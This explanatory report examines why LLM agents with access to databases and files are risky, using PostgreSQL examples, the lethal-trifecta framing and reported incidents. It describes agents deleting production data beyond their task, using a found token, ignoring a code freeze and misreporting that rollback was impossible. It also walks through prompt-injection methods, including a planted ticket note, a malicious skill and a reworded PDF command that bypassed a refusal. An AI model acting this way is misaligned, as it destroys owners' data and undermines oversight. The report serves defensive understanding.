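# Non-deterministic language models with access to sensitive data: why the combination is treated as a recurring risk

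## What does it mean to connect a language model to a sensitive data store?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Assistants such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT first let the public chat with one in writing. Companies now also let models query databases, edit files, send email and change settings in cloud accounts. Engineers call a model an agent when it runs in a loop, choosing an action, receiving the result and then choosing the next.

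A sensitive data store is a database, file system, mailbox or cloud account in which a mistake can do serious harm. Data may be disclosed to someone with no right to it, altered so that it is wrong, or lost. A good backup reverses most losses and many alterations, but there is no way to undo the disclosure of a customer list once a stranger has copied it.

In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom advise organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. They recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks for now, though many companies already use them for more than this.

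An online shop might use an agent to run its support desk. The agent reads each customer ticket, looks up the order in the shop's PostgreSQL database and writes a reply. It needs a database login to look up orders.

### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. A Claude token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The model has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. At each step, it computes a score for every token in that vocabulary based on all the text so far, called the context. Software converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token and adds it to the end of the context, and then the step repeats.

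Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, work through the arithmetic for a support agent that has just received a refund request. They simplify by treating each of four possible next moves as a single token, and give the moves scores of 2.5 (look up the order), 1.35 (escalate the case), 1.0 (ask for clarification) and −1.0 (deny the request). The probability of move *i*, with score z_i, is

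p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where T is the temperature, a setting that sharpens or flattens the distribution. The scores stay the same in every row below; only T changes.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask | Deny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.9% | 8.7% | 4.3% | 0.1% |
| 1.0 | 63.7% | 20.2% | 14.2% | 1.9% |
| 2.0 | 45.3% | 25.5% | 21.4% | 7.9% |

At a temperature of 1, this toy agent denies the request outright about once in fifty tries on identical input. At 0.5, it does so about once in a thousand. As the temperature approaches zero, sampling becomes equivalent to choosing the highest-scoring token every time.

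Anthropic warns that identical inputs may produce different outputs even at temperature 0. Hydari and Iqbal attribute this partly to servers processing many customers' requests in shared batches. The make-up of a batch can very slightly change the scores a model gives to possible next tokens, which is enough to change the choice when two tokens are nearly tied. Developers also have less control over temperature than they once did. Anthropic's programming interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 on models released after Claude Opus 4.6, according to the tutorial site Real Python. Developers met the same restriction on OpenAI's GPT-5, and one posted the error message in a forum thread, *GPT-5 models*.

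A system is non-deterministic here if it can give different outputs for the same visible input. This variation comes more from how companies run language models than from the mathematics. Hydari and Iqbal show that two copies of a model produce identical text when they have the same weights, context, numerical conditions and stream of pseudo-random numbers. A business that pays to use a model over the internet controls few of these conditions.

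### The agent loop

A language model produces text, which cannot change a database by itself. To connect the model to a database, the developer gives it a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a specification of its inputs. The model can then output a tool call, a structured request naming one of the tools. Ordinary software carries out the request, because the model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's *How tool use works*.

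Suppose customer 4182 writes that a parcel has not arrived. The loop then goes as follows.

1. The shop's application assembles the context: standing instructions from the shop, the list of tools and the text of the ticket.
2. The model generates tokens, and these spell out a tool call.
3. The application reads the call and hands it to the software that runs queries, which connects to PostgreSQL under the agent's login.
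4. PostgreSQL returns some rows. The application adds them to the context and the model continues from there.

The cycle repeats until the model produces a reply to the customer instead of another tool call. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* documents for Claude, the call in step 2 would look roughly like this:

```json
{
  "type": "tool_use",
  "id": "toolu_01",
  "name": "execute_sql",
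  "input": {
    "query": "SELECT order_id, status, shipped_at FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 4182"
  }
}
```

The model wrote the query in SQL, the standard language for databases, one token at a time, just as it writes prose. A different token in a conversation usually changes the phrasing, but in a query it can change which data is returned. Hydari and Iqbal compare a condition that selects customers whose status is "active" with one that selects "active" or "pending". In the shop's case, a query that stops before the word WHERE returns every customer's orders.

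The database rows, the shop's instructions and the customer's ticket all end up in the same context. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an explainer on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, describes that context as one large document that grows with each step, in which the model cannot reliably tell data from instructions. An attacker can therefore redirect the agent by writing instructions in a ticket, which is known as prompt injection.

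Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open format that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Programs called MCP servers list the tools available to a model and carry out its calls. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, calls MCP the de facto standard. MCP's maintainers reported in July that developers download its main software kits close to half a billion times a month (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

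### What stands between the tool call and the data

Several components handle the call before any data moves, and each can check something different.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the standard that covers tool calls, includes a sample tool named `execute_sql` whose main input is a string holding the query to run. Software can confirm that the input is a string, but that check would also accept `DROP TABLE orders`, which deletes the whole table.

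The standard recommends that the application ask for confirmation before sensitive operations and let a person refuse any call. These steps are optional, and a support agent that answers tickets overnight may have nobody to ask. Some of the protocol support for confirmations is also recent. Inian Parameshwaran, head of product at the database company Supabase, said in the July announcement that the new version of the protocol would let Supabase's tools check with the user before running a query that would delete data, something its server design had made difficult.

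The MCP standard requires servers to validate all inputs and implement proper access controls. But the NSA found that many implementations omit authentication entirely, and that those that include it often fail to distinguish permission to read data from permission to create, update or delete it.

The last part of the connection is PostgreSQL itself, where a login is a role. An administrator grants the role privileges on each table: SELECT to read rows, INSERT to add them, UPDATE to change them, and DELETE to remove them. The role that owns a table can drop it, and a superuser role bypasses almost every permission check. For the missing parcel, the agent needs only SELECT on the orders table. Granting just that privilege follows the principle of least privilege, which gives an identity only the permissions its task requires.

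With that narrow login, any attempt by the model to alter or delete data fails with an error, whatever led the model to make it. The model can still disclose data, because an ordinary SELECT privilege covers every row, including other customers' rows, unless the administrator has also restricted which rows the role can read.

A hurried team may instead hand the agent the login that the shop's website already uses, one that can read and write everything. That is an over-scoped credential: a key that permits more than the task needs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that organisations often grant permissions too broadly at the design stage, and they treat an agent's privileges as directly setting the level of risk it can introduce. With the website's login, all three kinds of harm are one query away:

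- `SELECT name, address FROM customers` discloses the customer list if the result finds its way into a reply.
- `UPDATE customers SET email = 'new@example.com'` gives every customer the same email address, because it lacks a condition limiting it to one.
- `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'pending'` removes every order awaiting shipment.

PostgreSQL would run all three queries because the login is valid and the role holds the necessary privilege. An administrator might send the last one to clear out test data. A model might send it because it misread a ticket or followed instructions that an attacker had planted in one. In each case, PostgreSQL would receive the same text under the same role, with nothing in the query to show why it was sent.

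The customer has no database login but can send text to a system that has one. Security engineers call this the "confused deputy" problem, in which a trusted program uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. The agencies illustrate it with an imaginary procurement agent that has broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and sends crafted requests that use the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments, which a normal user could not do. Because these actions run under a trusted agent's identity, the audit records look legitimate, which delays detection. In a separate scenario about unexpected behaviour, a malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks an agent that installs software patches to clean up the firewall logs as well, and the agent deletes them because its permissions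 allow it.

### How a conventional application differs

The shop could have answered the same customer with a button marked "Where is my order?". Behind it, a programmer would have written something like this:

`SELECT order_id, status, shipped_at FROM orders WHERE customer_id = $1`

The `$1` is a slot. When a customer clicks the button, the application runs the same query with that customer's number in the slot. PostgreSQL treats whatever is in the slot as a value, never as part of the command. Programmers call this a parameterised query.

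A reviewer can read the website's source code and list every statement it is able to send to the database. If none of them deletes orders, the website does not delete orders even if its login permits it, barring a bug that lets outside text into a command. Many logins with excess permissions have caused no harm for years because the code never used those permissions. An agent with the same login and an `execute_sql` tool can write its own statements, so it can use any permission the login has.

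*Secure LLM Usage* (Aurelius and Vitruvius, 2026) contrasts conventional applications, which use deterministic logic to turn structured inputs into predictable outputs, with language models, which take in natural language that nobody can formally validate and return probabilistic output. It also notes that no equivalent of the parameterised query has yet emerged for prompt injection.

Conventional software has also destroyed plenty of data, and human engineers also write their own queries at a database prompt, which is one reason careful companies restrict who may do so. A shop can use a model without giving it `execute_sql`, a tool that accepts any query. It could instead offer the agent a tool called `lookup_order` that runs a query fixed by the programmer, so that the model decides only when to call it and with what order number. If the code also takes the customer's identity from the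 logged-in session, and not from the model, the agent cannot fetch another customer's order through that tool, even if it supplies the wrong number. This design is less flexible, because customers ask things that no programmer foresaw, and a tool that accepts any query can handle more of them.

With the general tool, a reviewer cannot list every query the agent might send. Hydari and Iqbal calculate that a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10^93 different sequences of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but that still leaves far too many valid queries to read before launch. The shop knows what its login permits, but not which of the permitted queries the agent will send. Because the model choosing the queries is probabilistic, the agent may also send a different one tomorrow for the same ticket.

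## What has gone wrong when nobody attacked the agent?

A support agent with the website's login could delete every pending order by misreading one ticket. The best-documented losses of this kind come from coding agents, which write software and run commands for a developer. They often use the developer's own keys, so a wrong command takes effect at once. In the cases below, agents deleted the data of the people they were working for, and no outsider had planted instructions in the agent's context or stolen a password.

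### Replit and SaaStr, July 2025

On Replit, a customer describes an app in ordinary English and an agent writes and hosts it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs the software-business community SaaStr, was nine days into building an app this way. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a post on a University of Alicante blog, describes the app as a front end for a database of business contacts. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing without permission. According to SaaStr, he warned the agent eleven separate times in capital letters.

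The agent nevertheless ran `npm run db:push` on the live database. In many projects that command changes the database's structure to match the code, which can delete tables. The records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies disappeared. SaaStr writes that the agent "panicked" when some queries came back empty, but that word comes from the agent's later output.

At the time, Replit gave each app a single database for both testing and live use, so an agent working on the test version could already write to the live records without having to look for a key. SaaStr admits that its team never imagined testing and live use shared a database.

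When Lemkin asked about getting the data back, the agent replied that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that every version was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) reproduces his posts describing this and asking why the agent had "lied". The agent may simply have lacked information. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that it had no access to the right internal documentation, and Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin also thought it might not have known its options. Either way, a user who believed the reply would have given up on data that one command could restore.

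Masad called the deletion unacceptable, offered Lemkin a refund and began giving every app separate development and live databases. Replit also promised a mode that lets the agent discuss plans without changing anything. SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that the planning mode would enforce a freeze. The freeze had only been text in the agent's context. Separate databases remove the agent's access to the live data, so they protect it whatever the model outputs.

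### DataTalks.Club, February 2026

Alexey Grigorev founded DataTalks.Club, whose free courses have taught data engineering to more than 100,000 people. The curriculum includes Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, so he was not new to the tool when the accident happened. Terraform builds cloud infrastructure from written descriptions and records everything it has built in a state file. The command `terraform apply` creates anything in the description that is missing from the state file, and `terraform destroy` deletes everything the state file lists.

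On 26 February 2026 Grigorev was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to move a small website to Amazon Web Services (AWS). Grigorev's post-mortem, *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), gives the sequence:

1. Claude advised keeping the new site's infrastructure apart from that of the course platform. Grigorev overruled this to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. Grigorev had a new computer, and the state file was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform treated everything as missing and began to build duplicates. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command partway.
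3. Grigorev told Claude to work out which resources were duplicates and delete only those. Meanwhile Grigorev fetched the old Terraform folder, state file included, and pointed Claude to it for comparison.
4. Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. Grigorev did not notice.
5. Claude reported that it could not finish the deletion as it had been doing it and would run `terraform destroy` instead, which would be "cleaner and simpler".

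Grigorev read that message, found it logical and let the command run. The command would have been a reasonable way to remove the duplicates if the old state file had listed only duplicates. But the file listed the course platform, so Terraform deleted the platform's database, network, servers and load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries.

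Deleting the database also deleted its automated snapshots. Around midnight Grigorev bought a higher tier of AWS support, which adds about 10% to the monthly bill, and AWS staff found a snapshot that the customer console did not show. They restored the database from it, including one table with 1,943,200 rows, 24 hours after the deletion.

The first error was a small setup mistake on a new laptop, which Fortune (2026) identifies as the root cause. The duplicates it produced had not harmed the course platform. The loss also required the swapped file and the switch from deleting selected resources to deleting everything on a list. Grigorev accepts the blame for delegating those commands at all, and now reviews every plan and runs every destructive command by hand.

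### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS sells software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, the company was using Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, the company's founder, wrote an account of the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

The agent had a routine task in staging, the copy of a system that developers use for testing, and ran into a credential mismatch. It did not stop to report the problem. It searched for a key, found an API token in a file unrelated to the task, and sent a single request to Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. The operative part was this:

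`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume, a virtual disk, held the live database. Railway's system deleted it and its attached backups without prompting for confirmation. According to Crane, the deletion took nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Crane says that Railway never warned customers that such a token could also delete volumes, and that Railway offered no way to limit one. Railway disputes the second point. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens that cover one workspace or one project, and says that this token had account-wide scope, the broadest available. Abdelwahab also concedes that the choice was not obvious when creating a token, and that the easiest path gave more access than the work required. As Railway describes them, the narrower tokens limit where a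 key works but not what it can do there. Even so, a token confined to the staging environment should not have worked on the live volume.

Early reports treated the loss as permanent, and Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026) described the database as irretrievably destroyed. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether recovery was possible, and PocketOS was running on a three-month-old backup. Crane spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while their customers arrived to collect cars.

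Railway recovered the data, although PocketOS still lost a weekend. Crane announced the recovery on 27 April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), and Railway says that the customer has all of its data back. Crane and Railway were in open dispute at the time, which makes their agreement on this point more credible. The early reports were right about what PocketOS could restore by itself, but Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. Railway says that the deletion only made the customer's backups look unavailable in the dashboard.

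Other Railway customers have had less luck. On 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, antjanlaban (2026) asked for help on Railway's support forum in *Postgress volume lost*, after deleting the wrong volume through the same `volumeDelete` request. The post mentions no agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent because the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. After the PocketOS recovery, docrocket-mad asked for help with a different kind of deletion in *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. One reply said that Railway could do nothing unless the customer had made or enabled backups.

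When Crane first reported the deletion, Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, replied that it "1000% shouldn't be possible". Railway staff had described exactly that behaviour on the forum less than two weeks before. Railway has since extended the 48-hour window to deletions through the API. When Tom's Hardware reported on the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic about their part in the incident.

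### What a model's "confession" can establish

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. The agent quoted the rules it had broken and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given." Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* cautions that such a statement reads like a confession but is text generated from patterns in training data and the conversation so far.

Some of that text can be checked. Railway confirms the command and the use of a token stored on the user's machine. Crane says that the rule against destructive commands matches Cursor's published instructions and PocketOS's own project rules. But nobody can check the most quoted part, that the agent guessed the deletion would affect only staging. The model wrote it after the deletion, when its context already contained the rule, the command and the owner's demand for an explanation. That context makes an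 apologetic admission likely, whatever led the agent to run the command.

The Replit case gives a stronger reason for doubt. Tom's Hardware reported that the agent, when asked to score its own conduct, rated itself 95 out of 100 on a scale of data catastrophe and wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". It also told Lemkin, falsely, that a rollback was impossible. Since it was wrong about a feature of the platform it ran on, its account of its own motives deserves no more trust.

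A model's explanation is somewhat better evidence of why it acted when it is written before the action rather than after. Claude told Grigorev that it was about to run `terraform destroy` and gave a reason. The timing rules out an excuse invented later, but it does not prove that the stated reason led Claude to run the command.

### Deleted files, August to November 2026

In the second half of 2026, four people reported that Claude had deleted files belonging to them. In these cases the agent used the rights the user already had over those files, not a separate key.

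Claude Opus 5 deleted a Reddit user's whole profile folder after being asked to back up the computer, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup*, published on 7 August. The agent was apparently using a Unix-style command line on Windows, where `C:\Users` appears as `/c/Users`, and it seems to have mistaken the unfamiliar path for a backup saved in the wrong place. It then ran `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and its contents without asking for confirmation. Afterwards it wrote, "Sorry, typo." The user described losing an entire drive, although the reported command covered only the profile.

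Later that month the developer Sebastien Guillemot lost about 700 GB of data, including a week's work. He had asked the model Claude Fable for a script to delete the temporary files that agents leave behind. Fable proposed a check for agents that were still running, but Guillemot rejected the code as too complicated. Fable then started a second copy of itself to look for flaws in the script. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that Anthropic's software flagged the work as risky and switched automatically to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Opus ran the safety test, and a clash between variables caused the test to delete real files. The outlet suggests that the switch may have contributed, but nobody knows whether Fable would have run the same test safely.

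The September case is rare in that the agent's earlier successes were counted. A developer gave Claude Code eleven recovery tasks on software for analysing stock options, and the first ten finished without trouble. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), a Ukrainian report drawing on the technology site TechRadar, gives the fullest account. The developer had told the agent to copy the files it needed, correct and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. The eleventh task was to rebuild that test copy. The copy contained 614 Windows folders that were really links to the live files, and the agent followed them during the clean-up.

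The agent deleted about 55,550 files in 103 seconds, according to Cross (2026) in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Some 7,300 of these were meant to be deleted, but 48,218 belonged to the working system. The developer used Git, which stores earlier versions of files, but the agent had deleted Git's stored contents too. Git could still list thousands of file names, but it could not restore the files' contents.

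On 4 November, William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, asked Claude to renumber some pages. It deleted his current syllabus and a year of constitutional law lecture notes. Baude wrote on X that this had happened during lunch. *Чикагский профессор рассказал, как его подставила нейросеть Claude* (Карпенко, 2026) includes a Russian translation of the post. Baude recovered the files through Dropbox and shared the story as a public service announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*. Cross points out that Claude could not access Dropbox's version history.

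### Anthropic's own report

A developer that keeps full logs of its model's work can find problems that customers never notice. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites and systems. The cases fall into four groups: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, reaching data behind an access token or a fee, and getting around the limits of a web-reading tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies.

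The cases Anthropic describes in detail arose in ordinary work such as web search, data collection and filling in forms, according to *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. In most of them, Claude could not finish a task as given and worked around the restriction instead of stopping, which Anthropic calls persistence. The PocketOS agent did much the same when it met a credential mismatch and looked for another key. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. It adds that ambiguous tasks come up every day in real use, so better instructions cannot be the only defence.

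Anthropic judged that the cases found so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the security incidents it disclosed in July and September. Outsiders cannot fully check this judgement, which Anthropic made about its own product, because it withheld the names of the affected organisations and some details, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses. Anthropic says it notified every agency involved and briefed the White House. The White House responded by directing AI firms to secure their systems, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). Anthropic also switched off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm its security and monitoring.

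### What the cases have in common

Engineers who discuss these incidents tend to cite the same few features. The table shows whether five of them were present in each of the seven deletions. "Unclear" means the accounts above do not settle the point.

| Case | Ambiguous goal or obstacle | Unchecked assumption | Excess access | No confirmation step | Backups within reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
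| Replit | Obstacle: empty query results, by the agent's account | Yes, the user's: that test and live data were separate | Yes: test work could change live data | Yes | No: rollback worked |
| DataTalks.Club | Obstacle: the first method of deletion failed | Yes: that the state file listed only duplicates | Yes: one setup covered both projects | No: the owner saw the plan and allowed it | Mostly: AWS still held one snapshot |
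| PocketOS | Obstacle: credential mismatch | Probably: that the volume belonged to staging | Yes: a token for domains could delete disks | Yes | Partly: offsite copies survived |
| Backup request | Obstacle: the backup seemed misplaced | Yes: what the path referred to | User's own rights | Unclear | Unclear |
| 700 GB directory | No | Yes: that the test would delete nothing | User's own rights | Unclear | Unclear |
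| 48,218 files | No: the agent was to change only the copy | Yes: that the folders were not links | User's own rights | Unclear | Yes: Git's stored versions went too |
| Law notes | No: a simple renumbering | Unclear | User's own rights | Yes: the owner was at lunch | No: Dropbox kept old versions |

Access is the only feature that appears in every row, and only if the term is read broadly. In the three company cases, someone could have narrowed the access in advance with a different token, a separate database or a separate setup. In the four file cases, the users ran an agent under their own accounts, as people do with most programs, so the agent could delete whatever they could. Nobody had issued an overly powerful key, so better token management would not have helped, but a restricted folder or a separate account might have.

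An unchecked assumption is nearly as common, but it explains less than it seems to, because almost any mistaken deletion by a person or a program seems afterwards to have come from one. It helps explain an incident only where a specific check was available. For example, Claude could have compared the resources in the state file with the list of duplicates before it ran `terraform destroy`, and it could have tested whether each of the 614 folders was a link.

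In three of the seven cases the agent was not stuck on anything, and the harm came from routine clean-up or editing. Obstacles are therefore less common in these cases than Anthropic's term "persistence" might suggest. An instruction to stop and ask when blocked would have been relevant to PocketOS, but it would probably not have protected the law notes.

A confirmation step would not have prevented all of these deletions. At DataTalks.Club, Grigorev knew Terraform well and saw the proposed command, but he let it run because the message did not show which state file was in use. How long the damage lasted in each case depended largely on the backups.

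Written instructions also failed repeatedly. Lemkin had declared a freeze, PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands, Grigorev had asked for the removal of duplicates only, and the developer who lost 48,218 files had put the originals off limits. These cases don't show how often instructions work, because people have little reason to post about an agent that obeys them.

### How much weight the accounts can bear

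Almost everything known about these incidents comes from the people who lost data or from companies defending a product. Crane was angry, had contacted lawyers and wanted Railway to change. In its reply, Railway explained the deletion and also advertised its own agent tools. Grigorev's account is in one respect the most credible of the three, because he blames himself and reports that Claude had advised against the shared setup. The facts are fairly secure where opposing parties agree, as Crane and Railway do about the command, the token's excessive reach and the recovery.

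The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists five reports for the Replit case and three for PocketOS. Much of the press coverage of both cases is based on social media posts by Lemkin and Crane, so it does not amount to several independent investigations. The Reddit post about the 48,218 files has since disappeared, so readers have only second-hand versions.

Nobody knows how many similar tasks went well. One developer's project had ten successes before one failure, which is too little data to estimate a general rate, and the project drew public attention only because of the failure. The Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April made much the same mistake as the PocketOS agent, but nobody has counted how often engineers working unaided do this, so the agents' failure rate can't be compared with theirs either.

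The largest published search of agent logs shows how hard such counting is. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a scan of roughly 481 million transcripts for signs that Claude had reached the internet, after which Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that were flagged. The search found the four serious incidents that Anthropic already knew about, in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during security tests, and no others of similar or greater severity. An earlier, narrower search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four. Dividing four by 481 million would not give a failure rate for agents with access to a company's database, because Anthropic deliberately included many kinds of transcript and was looking for break-ins, not deletions of a user's own data.

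## How can someone else's text steer an agent into leaking or destroying data?

The deletions described so far happened without anyone tampering with what the agent read. But many agents routinely read text from strangers, such as customers' tickets, incoming email, web pages and suppliers' files. Anyone who wants the data such an agent can access can try prompt injection, which means writing text meant to make the agent follow their instructions instead of those of the people it works for.

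### From a ticket to a query

Suppose an online shop's support agent has a database login with broad permissions and a general-purpose tool, `execute_sql`. An attacker opens an ordinary customer account and sends a ticket about a late parcel. Further down in the ticket, the attacker adds a fake note from the shop's technical staff, asking for other customers' names and addresses in the reply. The agent then processes the ticket as it would any other.

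1. The application puts the ticket into the context, after the shop's standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model scores its next token on all of that text at once. The false note resembles a genuine instruction, so it can make a query on the customers table more likely than one about the parcel.
3. If the model writes that query, the application passes it to PostgreSQL.
4. PostgreSQL checks whether the agent's role may read the customers table. It may, so PostgreSQL returns the rows.
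5. The application adds the rows to the context, the model copies them into its reply, and the application sends the reply to the attacker.

The model failed at step 2, when it treated a customer's text as an instruction from the shop, and its broad login allowed that mistake to cause a leak. The attacker didn't steal a password or find a bug in the database. If the shop had offered only the narrow `lookup_order` tool, the same ticket could have misled the model just as badly, but the attacker would have obtained only their own order.

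The false note could instead contain an instruction to delete old orders. If the role has the DELETE privilege, the harm is complete at step 4, regardless of what the reply contains.

Text can also reach the agent's context by less obvious routes. Anthropic's engineering post *How we contain Claude across products* gives the example of a connector to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. A connector that a company has checked for malware can still load a project's README file containing an attacker's instructions. Engineers call this indirect prompt injection because the attacker's text arrives in material the agent fetches, rather than in the user's own message as in direct prompt injection.

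### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) says he named prompt injection after SQL injection, an older attack on websites, because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content.

SQL injection is possible when a careless programmer builds a database query by joining fixed SQL to whatever a visitor types into a field. The field may be meant for a surname to search for, but a visitor can type a fragment of SQL instead. The database receives one string, with nothing to mark which characters came from the programmer, so it runs the visitor's fragment as part of the command.

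Parameterised queries, such as the shop's order lookup with its `$1` slot, prevent this when programmers use them properly, because PostgreSQL fixes the structure of the command before it uses the visitor's text. The protection does not depend on recognising an attack, so clever wording does not help an attacker get past it.

A language model has no separate slot for outside text. Developers mark where the company's instructions end and where a user's message or a tool's result begins, but those markers are tokens in the same sequence as everything else, and the model gives them weight only because it was trained to. No step fixes what the model will do before that text arrives.

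Better markers would not remove a deeper difficulty, which is that the shop wants the ticket to influence the agent. If a customer writes "Please send it to my office instead", the agent should act on it. A database never needs to execute instructions contained in the value in a slot, but a support agent that ignored every request in a ticket would be useless. The model therefore has to judge which requests this customer is entitled to make, and it does so with the same probabilistic process that generates its text. Researchers have designed systems that restore some of the separation between instructions and data by putting ordinary software around the model, but the model itself still reads both in a single stream.

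### The lethal trifecta, and what it leaves out

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is a quick way to tell whether an attacker could steal data through an agent. The danger exists when one agent combines three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could control;
- the ability to communicate with the outside in a way that could carry data away.

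The third capability, sending data out, includes more than email. An agent that cannot send email may still be able to request a web address, load an image from a remote server or show the user a link, and each of these can carry stolen text inside the address. Willison describes how GitHub's MCP server combined all three capabilities in a single tool. It could read public bug reports that anyone could file, read private code, and publish proposed changes where outsiders could see them.

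Willison also lists 14 products in which the same kind of leak appeared between April 2023 and February 2025, including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and Claude's iOS app. The vendors fixed almost all of the leaks promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took out. Those fixes do not protect a company that builds its own agent from different vendors' tools, because no single vendor can see the whole combination.

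The support agent has all three capabilities, and the shop cannot easily remove one. The agent's job is to read customers' text and write back to them. But the shop can reduce the agent's access to private data by limiting each conversation to the records of the customer who started it.

The trifecta describes theft much better than deletion, because an agent with no way to reach the attacker can still read a file containing malicious instructions and delete a database.

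| Harm | Attacker's text in the context | Permission the agent must hold | Route back to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Needed | Read | Needed |
| Alteration | Needed | Write | Not needed |
| Loss | Needed | Delete or overwrite | Not needed |

A company that follows Willison's advice by cutting off outward communication has therefore addressed only the first row. Egress control, which limits where data may be sent, doesn't address the other two rows, because they depend on what the agent may change. Willison's examples are all leaks, possibly because theft gives an attacker more to sell than vandalism does.

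### Deletions that researchers set off

In October 2024 Anthropic released a test version of computer use, which let Claude view a screen, use the mouse and keyboard, and run shell commands. Martin (2024), in *Indirect Prompt Injection of Claude Computer Use*, reports how the security company HiddenLayer made Claude destroy the system it was running on. The user asked Claude to follow the set-up instructions in a PDF, to which Martin had added a command that would delete every file.

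On the first attempt, Claude flagged the command as dangerous and stopped. Martin rewrote the planted text to make the danger harder to recognise and the command seem acceptable. Claude then deleted the entire file system.

The scenario favoured the attacker, because the user had told Claude to do what the document said. Martin also does not say how many attempts were made. Still, the sequence shows the weakness of relying on the model to spot danger, since the attacker could try again after Claude refused. The result is dated, as the Claude models of 2024 are several generations old. At the time, Anthropic's model documentation, which Willison quoted, recommended using the feature in a dedicated virtual machine, with limited access to sensitive data and a human in the loop for sensitive tasks. A virtual machine would not have stopped Claude from running the command, but it would have limited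 the user's loss to the contents of that machine.

*We Asked an AI Agent to Close a Linear Ticket* (Migdal, 2026) describes a database deletion that the security firm Eve Security staged that year. A developer asked the agent in Cursor, the coding tool that PocketOS had used, to carry out a task from the issue tracker Linear. The agent read the ticket and loaded a skill for handling tickets. A skill is a small reusable file of instructions, and this one included an instruction to drop the table `insurance_claims`. The agent dropped the table and confirmed that it was gone.

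The harmful instruction was in the skill, despite the post's title, and the agent trusted the skill as much as the developer's request. Migdal compares skills to software packages. Few teams would knowingly run an unreviewed package with access to a live database, but they load unreviewed skills into agents that have that access. The comparison is apt. Teams install skills on purpose, so this weakness exists even if the agent never reads a stranger's ticket.

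Migdal's remedy is a security product that sits between the agent and the database and assesses the intent of each action. Migdal argues in part that database permissions don't distinguish between a person, a script and a model using an account. That is true, but a narrower login would have stopped this deletion without assessing intent, because a role that does not own a table cannot drop it, whoever is using the role. Migdal names neither the model nor the number of runs, so the demonstration shows that such a deletion can happen, but not how often it would.

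### Credentials sent out in 24 of 25 runs

In February 2026, Anthropic staged a controlled attack on its own staff. One of its researchers emailed an employee a prompt to paste into Claude Code, presented as an ordinary request from a colleague. Most of the prompt was routine set-up steps, but it also asked Claude to read the file that holds the employee's Amazon Web Services keys and send its contents to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that when the team repeated the prompt 25 times, Claude sent out the credentials 24 times.

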